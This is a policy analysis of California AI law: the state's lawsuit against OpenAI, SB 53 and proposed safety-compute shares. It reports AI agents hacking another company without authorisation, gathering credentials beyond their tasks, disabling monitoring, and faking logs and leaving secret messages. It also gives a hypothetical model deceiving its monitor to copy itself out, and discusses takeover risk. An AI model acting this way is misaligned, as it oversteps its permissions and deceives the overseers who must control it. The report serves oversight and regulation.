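Other developers may have had similar incidents. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and noted that no law required the others to do so. OpenAI's list may be unusually long because its controls are worse, because it searches harder for failures, or because the state's investigators asked about them.

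### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation in September and soon served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and for-profit arms, in San Francisco Superior Court.

He argues that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, by assuring the public of strict control and constant oversight while testing dangerous models with neither. He also argues that the company is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community, such as a factory polluting a town's water. On this theory, OpenAI's experiments endanger everyone with an internet-connected computer.

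The complaint's title page cites the statutes for the deception and nuisance claims but not SB 53. SB 53 would have been a weak basis for a suit over the breach because, as KQED reported, its incident rule did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The state could still invoke SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, which allows it to sue over practices that break other laws, but neither claim depends on SB 53.

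Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also wants the company to restore money that people and organizations lost, and to pay $2,500 for each violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counts 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if it counts a million misled users. The court-ordered changes probably matter more to OpenAI than a fine at the low end.

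The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Bonta writes that the company answered subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. He said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

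OpenAI and Bonta disagree most about whether the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI blames a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled agents. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's timeline supports Bonta, because its agents had reached the internet in May and taken administrator control of an internal service in June. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the job covered models hacking through infrastructure to reach an objective. A court could accept this evidence and still find that the harm so far is too limited for a public nuisance.

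### From a breach to extinction

In the complaint Bonta goes beyond hacking. He quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". To get from the events of July to that outcome, an argument needs four premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. Developers will build AI that outperforms people at most work that brings power, such as research, hacking and persuasion.
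2. Some of these systems will pursue aims that nobody gave them, or break rules to reach the aims they were given.
3. Developers and governments will fail to notice or stop them in time.
4. The systems will then kill everyone or take control permanently.

Because the argument depends on all four, their probabilities multiply. Someone who assigns them 90, 60, 50 and 40 percent gets about 11 percent, while someone who agrees on the first three but gives the last 2 percent gets about half a percent. Two people can therefore interpret the July reports the same way and still have estimates of extinction risk that differ by a factor of twenty.

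The incidents give some support to the premise about ability. Agents found unknown flaws in the software of two companies, combined them, divided the labor and kept going for days. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorized attack. But hacking is one skill, and it suits AI especially well because a program can test thousands of attempts quickly and see at once which worked.

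The premise about rule-breaking has much stronger support. No one told the models to attack Hugging Face, and some agents did so after writing that it was probably unauthorized. Some also stopped working on their own tasks to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Theorists of AI risk have long predicted this pattern, which they call instrumental convergence. Access and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with a harmless goal may still try to acquire them. However, OpenAI had chosen a permissive setup, and the behavior depends heavily on the setup. OpenAI found that the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

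The evidence on oversight is mixed. OpenAI missed warning signs for about eight weeks, although it already had a tool that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It had not run the tool on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is reassuring if the tools keep working, but according to Boone's summary of the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The company later published research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

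Whether developers would stop in time also depends partly on whether they are willing to. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August, at what it called significant cost. But according to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in its latest index that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

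The incidents give almost no support to the final premise. Nobody died, Hugging Face ended the intrusion on its own, and OpenAI shut the model down within days of tracing the attack. OpenAI reported no attempt by the agents to copy the model out of the company or resist the shutdown. To threaten humanity, a system would have to survive a determined effort to remove it and gain some means of mass killing or lasting control, and the July incidents tested neither ability.

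### How experts rate the danger

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of extinction from AI at more than 10 percent within a decade but rates current models as low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, AISN #81. The two judgments are consistent because, if systems improve quickly, nearly all of the danger lies in models that don't exist yet. In that case, the July agents matter mainly as a clue to how those models might behave.

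Surveys find wide disagreement. In the largest, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent for AI in general and 10 percent when the question specified a failure to control AI. A specific cause can't be more likely than all causes together, so respondents probably did not hold these estimates very firmly. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The question did not ask for a probability, and the experts who worried least also tended to know least about the safety arguments. Both surveys were conducted before the incidents.

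Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that fears of AI becoming a threat to humanity were "complete B.S." He argued that language models can't really plan or understand the physical world, and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. His point about planning looks weak now that agents have coordinated an intrusion over several days. His point about domination is stronger, but a difficult test was enough to lead the July agents to seek access to other people's systems, with no sign of any such desire.

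Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more durable case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI spreads through society slowly, that organizations won't give important powers to systems that haven't proved reliable in smaller matters, and that familiar measures such as monitoring and restricted access can keep people in control. The breach partly fits this view, since ordinary precautions that OpenAI had skipped would probably have stopped it. But the agents used power that nobody had given them, which fits badly with the argument that organizations will withhold such power.

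These sceptics and people like Hubinger disagree mainly about whether what happened in July was an ordinary security failure. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company for treating its problem as mostly prosaic. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told reporters in a story carried by Calcalist that the people who build these tools "aren't keeping pace with the responsibility" of controlling them. One can accept Chiodo's judgment without taking a view on extinction, and it is enough to justify some regulation. A cap on self-improvement depends more on the argument for existential risk, since its main purpose is to prevent systems far stronger than those involved in July.

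### Whether the bill would have changed anything

Most of the December bill's duties would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face breach. The monthly compute report might even have made OpenAI look better, because the company runs hacking tests to decide what safeguards a model needs and could reasonably have counted the chips used in the attack as safety compute. An outside evaluator checking that figure would have had no obvious reason to ask whether the sandbox was secure. A report for July would also have come out after the attack.

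The waiting period would probably have failed as well, because a developer would use the wait to test its new model, and the agents escaped during testing. The first notes appeared earlier, while OpenAI was still training the models. If the wait applied only to training other models, it would not have covered the tests. A cap on self-improvement would not have covered them for the same reason, although slower research might have given staff more time to follow up on what a team had seen in May.

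The minimum safety share is the provision most likely to have helped. Reading the reasoning of thousands of agents takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI has since said that it is putting significantly more into this monitoring. If Cal OES had ordered a higher share in the spring, the company might have extended its monitoring to the hacking tests and caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face. But it could also have used the extra compute for something else and left the tests unmonitored. If its powers depend on a finding of danger, Cal OES would also have needed grounds for one before ordering the increase.

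More direct rules would have required monitoring of every test that involves a dangerous ability, secure isolation, and a halt when staff can't explain an alert. OpenAI has adopted a version of the halt rule. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule would probably have prevented the breach if it had been in force on June 27. Nothing similar appears in accounts of the December bill, though Newsom's recommendations come closer because they include independent testing during development and emergency shutdowns.

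The bill could do more after an incident than before one. Cal OES might use an incident like the Hugging Face breach as evidence that developers are losing control, and then order a higher safety share or a longer wait. But it would first have to know about the incident. The Hugging Face breach became public because the victim, another technology company, noticed the intrusion and announced it. The state learned of the other 79 incidents from OpenAI, and Bonta is still trying to get the details.

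## SB 53, the disclosure law already in force

SB 53, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report some incidents to the state. But it lets each company write its own safety rules, and it does not require anyone outside the company to check whether the company follows them.

Ziosi and colleagues explain that legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and acting too late if they wait. SB 53 therefore tries to produce evidence first. Companies design their own precautions and disclose how well they work, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The law is much more specific about what companies must disclose than about how public bodies should check it.

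### One model from training to release

Suppose a company called Halden starts training a model in February 2027. SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), determines what Halden must do at each stage.

Halden plans to use 8 × 10^25 operations for the main training run and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. The law adds these together, and the total of 1.2 × 10^26 passes the threshold of 10^26. Halden becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts the run, because the law counts the compute it intends to use.

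Halden and its affiliates also had $900 million in revenue in 2026. Most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A rival with the same compute and $400 million in revenue would have to publish a short report when it releases a model, report serious incidents and not punish whistleblowers, but it would not need a safety framework.

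Halden does need a framework, which has to cover ten topics, including the levels of ability at which a model might pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions Halden takes at those levels, and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model). The law sets no standard for any of these topics. For example, Halden has to describe its approach to using outside testers, but it could choose to use very few. Halden then has to follow its framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently relax a precaution on June 1, release a model on June 10 and explain the change on June 30.

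In April, Halden's engineers start using the model to write code. Halden's framework must explain how the company reviews the risks before it uses a model extensively internally. Halden also sends Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 doesn't make Halden wait before using the model, and it gives Cal OES no power to object. In May, Halden lets an outside firm test the model. The law doesn't count this as deployment, so Halden doesn't have to publish a report yet.

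Halden has to tell Cal OES about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

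If Halden's model fed false logs to the monitoring software so it could copy itself to an outside server, that might count as deception of the last kind. If the copy then took over a chemical plant and put workers in imminent danger, Halden would have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of Cal OES.

A safety employee who suspects that Halden is hiding the incident can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Halden can't retaliate if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Halden must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If a fired employee shows that the report contributed to the firing, Halden has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would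 have fired them anyway. But these protections cover only people whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical incidents. A programmer on another team who saw the same false logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Halden releases the model in June. By then it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Because Halden is a large developer, the report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Halden can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

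If Halden breaks its own framework, misses a report or makes a materially false statement about its safety practices, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue for. Even for the smallest company in the "large" category, the maximum fine for one violation would be about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

### What the Legislature removed

SB 53 started as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version 37–0. According to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he added the disclosure duties in July 2025, drawing on a report by the experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047.

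An earlier version of SB 53 was stronger than the current law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 16 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes an amendment that would have required a yearly outside audit of whether each company followed its own safety protocol. The audits would have started in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The requirement had been removed by September 11. The committee's second analysis, which has the same title, lists the removal among several changes made to address "opposition concerns".

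The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill even after the changes. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it. Winshell attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). The Senate agreed to the final text 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

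The committee did not explain the opponents' specific objections to audits. But Newsom had vetoed a bill with mandatory audits the year before, so Wiener had good reason to doubt that he would sign another. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) treats SB 53 as what was politically feasible in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers bills from multiple states through June 2026, found that the strictest had failed while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law.

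Removing the audits had no effect in 2026, since they were still four years away. Changes to the definition of an incident mattered much sooner. The July version would have required companies to report a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and to report deception whether or not it showed an increased catastrophic risk. The enacted law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and deception only if it shows an increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified under the July version, because OpenAI's agents took private code and left another company to deal with the intrusion.

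Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, replaced public assessments of internal use with confidential summaries, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted. But legislators also broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering its threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

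Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI objected most to the lack of any systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### The record since January 2026

At least two developers have written documents specifically for the law. TensorFeed, an unsigned website and so a weak source, lists a Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 and a Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. Both companies also keep a separate voluntary safety policy. The drawback for the public is that a company can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, where breaking them is less likely to violate SB 53.

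The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first known accusation of a breach five weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required extra safeguards at this level against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

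OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, now a sponsor of Becker's bill, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no SB 53 case over the model is publicly known. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

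At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the incident rule, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the clause on deception could have required a report.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each part of that clause. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the test was arguably not one "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived the company. It is clearer now, because METR later found that agents had left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest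 to meet, since the damage was small and far from the mass harm the law describes. One could reply that the law's list of catastrophic events includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control. Still, a company could easily conclude that it need not report such an incident.

They also point out that the rule is backwards. A state wants incident reports partly to find out whether a failure signals a larger danger, but SB 53 requires a report only after the company has established that it does. The report can be little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies.

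A duty to report would have added little in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI announced its role within two days of tracing the attack. It would matter more when no victim comes forward. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and that those incidents didn't trigger the law either. A Cal OES spokesperson defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. That is a reasonable argument for excluding a stolen laptop, but a much weaker one for excluding a model that escapes its developer's control.

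How well companies comply with the rest of the law is largely unknown. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". There appears to be no systematic study. Stanford Law School published an analysis ten days after the law took effect. It covered only the text and found that the law requires "disclosure of intentions" without verified compliance. Ziosi and colleagues wrote a guide for officials implementing the law and did not test whether companies comply.

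For now, Cal OES mainly collects and reviews reports, through a portal that its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as open to developers and the public. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. The attorney general must produce a similar summary of whistleblower reports. Because the reporting threshold is high, the first incident summary could be nearly empty even if things had gone wrong.

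The law's former critics and its main defender now want it strengthened. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Newsom, who signed SB 53, called its contents "baseline requirements" in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Two months later, the recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed that the state set the standards that SB 53 leaves to companies.

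### What Becker's bill would add

Becker's bill mostly regulates things that SB 53 does not. "Nothing reported" in the table means that press accounts of the December bill do not mention that duty, although the bill's text could contain it.

| | SB 53 | Becker's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The five moving fastest, not named |
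| Safety framework | Published; the company sets the content | Nothing reported |
| Report at release | Required for every new frontier model | Nothing reported |
| Incidents | Cal OES within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if danger is imminent | Nothing reported |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety employees | Nothing reported |
| Resources | No figures required | Spending in the October proposal; monthly compute in the December bill |
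| Safety share | None | A set percentage in October; in December, a minimum Cal OES could order |
| Outside checks | The company describes its own approach | Independent evaluators verify the figures |
| Use inside the company | Confidential risk summaries, usually quarterly | A wait before use |
| Self-improvement | No limit | A cap on its share of compute |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Unknown |

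The resource figures would be the clearest addition to SB 53. Under SB 53 alone, Halden could publish an impressive framework and give its safety team 1 percent of its chips, and neither the public nor Cal OES would learn the percentage. The two laws could also work together, because SB 53 already bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and an inflated figure for safety compute might count as one.

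The bill overlaps most with SB 53 on internal use. Halden already has to review a new model's risks before using it extensively, and to summarize its assessments for Cal OES. A waiting period would give the agency time to read a summary before engineers start using the model. For this to work, the bill would have to require the summary at the start of the wait, since a quarterly summary could arrive after the wait ends.

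According to press accounts, the evaluators would verify the compute reports but not necessarily whether a company follows its safety framework, which is what the abandoned audits were for. A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would still depend on the company's reading of its own rules, unless the attorney general went to court. The gap in incident reporting would also remain. If one of Halden's models broke into a hospital's records in 2028 and nobody was hurt, Halden might have to give the state a detailed account of its chips that month without having to report the break-in.

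The way Becker's bill chooses companies also fits poorly with the criteria in SB 53. That law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update its definitions. The department must favor definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will apply to it. A ranking that shifts with rivals' progress does poorly on all three. The department's advice should reach the Legislature around the time of the first hearing on Becker's bill, and would give him an easy reason to replace the ranking with a fixed threshold.

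## Fixing a share for safety: OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and rules in other industries

OpenAI once promised a fifth of its compute to safety research, and people who knew the work say that it delivered only a small fraction of that. Part of the trouble was that nobody had settled what the 20 percent was a percentage of. A legislature that wants to require a safety share has to answer the same question, and it also has to expect companies to look for the cheapest way to comply. (The percentage in Becker's October proposal is unknown, and the December bill may leave the number to Cal OES.)

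### What OpenAI promised

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company would put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" into this problem over four years, and that they hoped to solve it in that time. They needed a lot of compute because they planned to build an AI system about as good at safety research as a person and then run it at enormous scale.

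The words "to date" tie the promise to the chips OpenAI had bought or contracted for by July 2023, so the amount promised stayed fixed while the company kept growing. Suppose the promise came to 20 units of compute, spread evenly at 5 units a year, and OpenAI's total use went from 100 units in the first year to 200, 400 and 800 in the next three. OpenAI would have kept its promise even though safety's share of the total fell from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

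The schedule was just as vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said its members never learned how the company would calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly all of the promised computing power in the last.

The announcement also leaves unclear which teams were supposed to get the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted some of their work toward the 20 percent. It could not easily have counted work on ChatGPT's safety, because it described work on existing products as separate.

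### What the team got

About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its chips came out of the ordinary budget, which managers reset every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between resets, but managers routinely turned the team down. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of chips.

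Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its chips. One source said the shortage had existed from the start.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the ten-month-old team and moved its roughly 25 other members elsewhere in the company. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

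Kahn's sources were anonymous, and researchers nearly always want more chips than they get. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the team got around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. That is too little even if the promise meant 5 percent a year. It is consistent with the promise only if OpenAI could leave nearly all of the compute until the fourth year, and OpenAI dissolved the team during the first year.

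The pledge's four years run until July 2027, and no public accounting of it is known. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left by August 2024. By then, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a different approach, with more testing of models under development and less theory about how to make future ones safe.

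In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring was adding about 20 percent in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The monitoring uses real compute, but it doesn't fulfil OpenAI's earlier pledge. The 20 percent is a share of the compute used for the monitored work, so if that work takes 30 of every 100 chips, the monitoring takes another 6. The monitoring is also for today's models, whereas Superalignment was meant to prepare for much stronger ones.

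Newer pledges tend to omit specific numbers. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models and accept independent audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety.

### The call for a third

Three months after OpenAI's pledge, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. The 25 signers included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published the final version on May 20, 2024, the day before Kahn's article appeared.

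The researchers argued that a company can make a model more capable by training a bigger one on more chips, but that this would not solve safety problems. Their examples included how to supervise a model that produces false but convincing answers, how to see what goes on inside it, and how to test for dangerous abilities when a model might behave differently under test. They expected these problems to need dedicated effort and perhaps breakthroughs, and they did not know whether the breakthroughs would come in time. Few people had worked on these problems, though, so extra money might help a lot. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

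This is a good argument for spending much more than companies did in 2023, but it doesn't establish one-third as the right share, and the researchers don't derive that number. They call it "comparable" to what the same organizations spend on capabilities, which is true only if another large part of the budget goes to neither safety nor capabilities. The publication figure is also a rough guide, because it counts papers rather than dollars and companies leave much of their research unpublished.

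The one-third proposal also defines safety work broadly. It includes bias, the values of different populations, and defenses against influence operations, as well as the control of advanced systems. A company could meet the one-third share while spending little on the problem Superalignment was set up to solve.

Other proposed percentages have even less support. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post that drew little attention, suggested that developers commit 25 percent of their compute to safety once models score 205 on an index of AI ability, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent is the midpoint of the 20 to 30 percent of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety. That money pays for things like containment buildings, which engineers already know how to design, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much research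 an unsolved problem needs. The post's trigger is a better idea, because it lets a company promise a large share before it has to set any compute aside.

### What developers spend now

The best current figure comes from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers report how they allocate compute and gave a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-led research took about 12 percent.

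The 6 percent covers a single week, and Gan notes that it depends on best-effort labels. Anthropic chose both the week and the labels. A company that finished a large training run on July 12 would show a higher safety share the following week even if its safety work hadn't changed. Anthropic also warned, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage doesn't measure the company's total effort. That is a fair point, since a researcher who spends a month working out why a model gave a deceptive answer may use very few chips, but one would also expect a company with a low percentage to make it.

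Gan collects several somewhat better figures for research as a whole. Outside analysts estimated that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. For 2026, Gan uses the registration statement Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Compute for paying customers was at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year, leaving at least 73 percent for research, model development, internal use and free users together. If research alone took about 70 percent, 6 percent of research compute would be roughly 4 percent of all compute.

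R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. Bengio and Hinton's group asked for one-third, which would be about $3.2 billion over those six months. The amount Anthropic spent on safety is not public. Multiplying the total by 6 percent would be wrong, because the budget includes salaries and safety researchers may use fewer chips per person than their colleagues. Staff shares are even harder to find. One of the few public headcounts, Superalignment's 25 or so members, is for 2024.

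Most companies don't publish how much compute they use to train each model, though they already know the figure. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) asked them on December 7 to disclose it. A safety share would take more work to report. Anthropic's registration statement, for example, describes compute as a single pool that the company plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic would have to start keeping new records before it could report a safety share every month.

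### One budget, four answers

An example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose Halden, the made-up developer used earlier to explain SB 53, spends $1 billion and uses 100 million chip-hours a year on research and development.

| Halden's activity (invented figures) | Money, $ million | Compute, million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models pursue what people intend) | 40 | 2 |
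| Interpretability (finding out how models work inside) | 20 | 1 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 20 | 1 |
| Security | 80 | 1 |
| Content filtering | 40 | 5 |
| Training for helpfulness | 100 | 15 |
| Everything else, mostly capabilities | 700 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

Under a narrow definition of safety that counts only alignment, interpretability and dangerous-capability tests, Halden's share is 8 percent of spending and 4 percent of compute. A broad definition that adds security, content filtering and training for helpfulness raises those figures to 30 and 25 percent. Halden could therefore truthfully report anything from 4 to 30 percent, depending on the definition and measure it used.

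Both definitions are defensible. Leaving out security would be odd in a year when OpenAI's agents took over one of its research clusters, and training for helpfulness does make a model easier to control. But Halden would pay for both anyway, because thieves want its model and customers want useful answers. A regulator who counted that money would learn little about whether Halden does the safety work it has no commercial reason to do.

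Suppose a law requires Halden to spend 20 percent of its research money on safety, but lets companies use any reasonable definition of safety. Under a narrow definition, Halden spends 8 percent. By also counting helpfulness training and content filtering as safety, it can report 22 percent without reassigning any researchers. Measured by compute, the same change raises the share from 4 percent to 24 percent.

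A company can also raise its safety share by shrinking the denominator. If 60 million of Halden's chip-hours go to a few very large training runs, the company could classify those runs as product development rather than research. Its 4 million hours of narrow safety work would then be 10 percent of the remaining 40 million. If it also used the broad definition of safety work, the share would be over 60 percent. A regulator who counted all compute, including another 100 million hours for serving customers, would get 2 percent for the narrow safety work.

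Halden could also use cruder methods, such as giving its safety team the chips it was about to retire, much as OpenAI reportedly did. If those chips are a third as fast as the rest, 4 percent of the hours would provide only about 1.4 percent of the computing power. Halden could also repeatedly run the same safety experiment on idle machines at the end of the month, which would pass an audit of hours but produce no new findings.

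Some of these problems can be fixed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job with its user, chip type and hours, convert the hours into a common unit that accounts for chip speed, and then classify each job. Anything that helps capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety, so Halden's helpfulness training would count as capabilities work. The conversion would correct for the old chips, and a separate category for idle compute would make it harder to hide unused machines.

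In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI. They want a definition that still works when companies rename what they do. They note that the most robust definition would count everything a company does as capabilities, but they don't adopt it, partly because a company under a cap should be able to put its remaining chips into safety.

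The strict line has a drawback too, because it would discourage some of the most useful safety work. Interpretability research might show engineers why a model fails at long tasks, and that finding would make the model both safer and more capable. If such research doesn't count toward the safety share, Halden has a reason to drop it in favor of research that could never improve a product.

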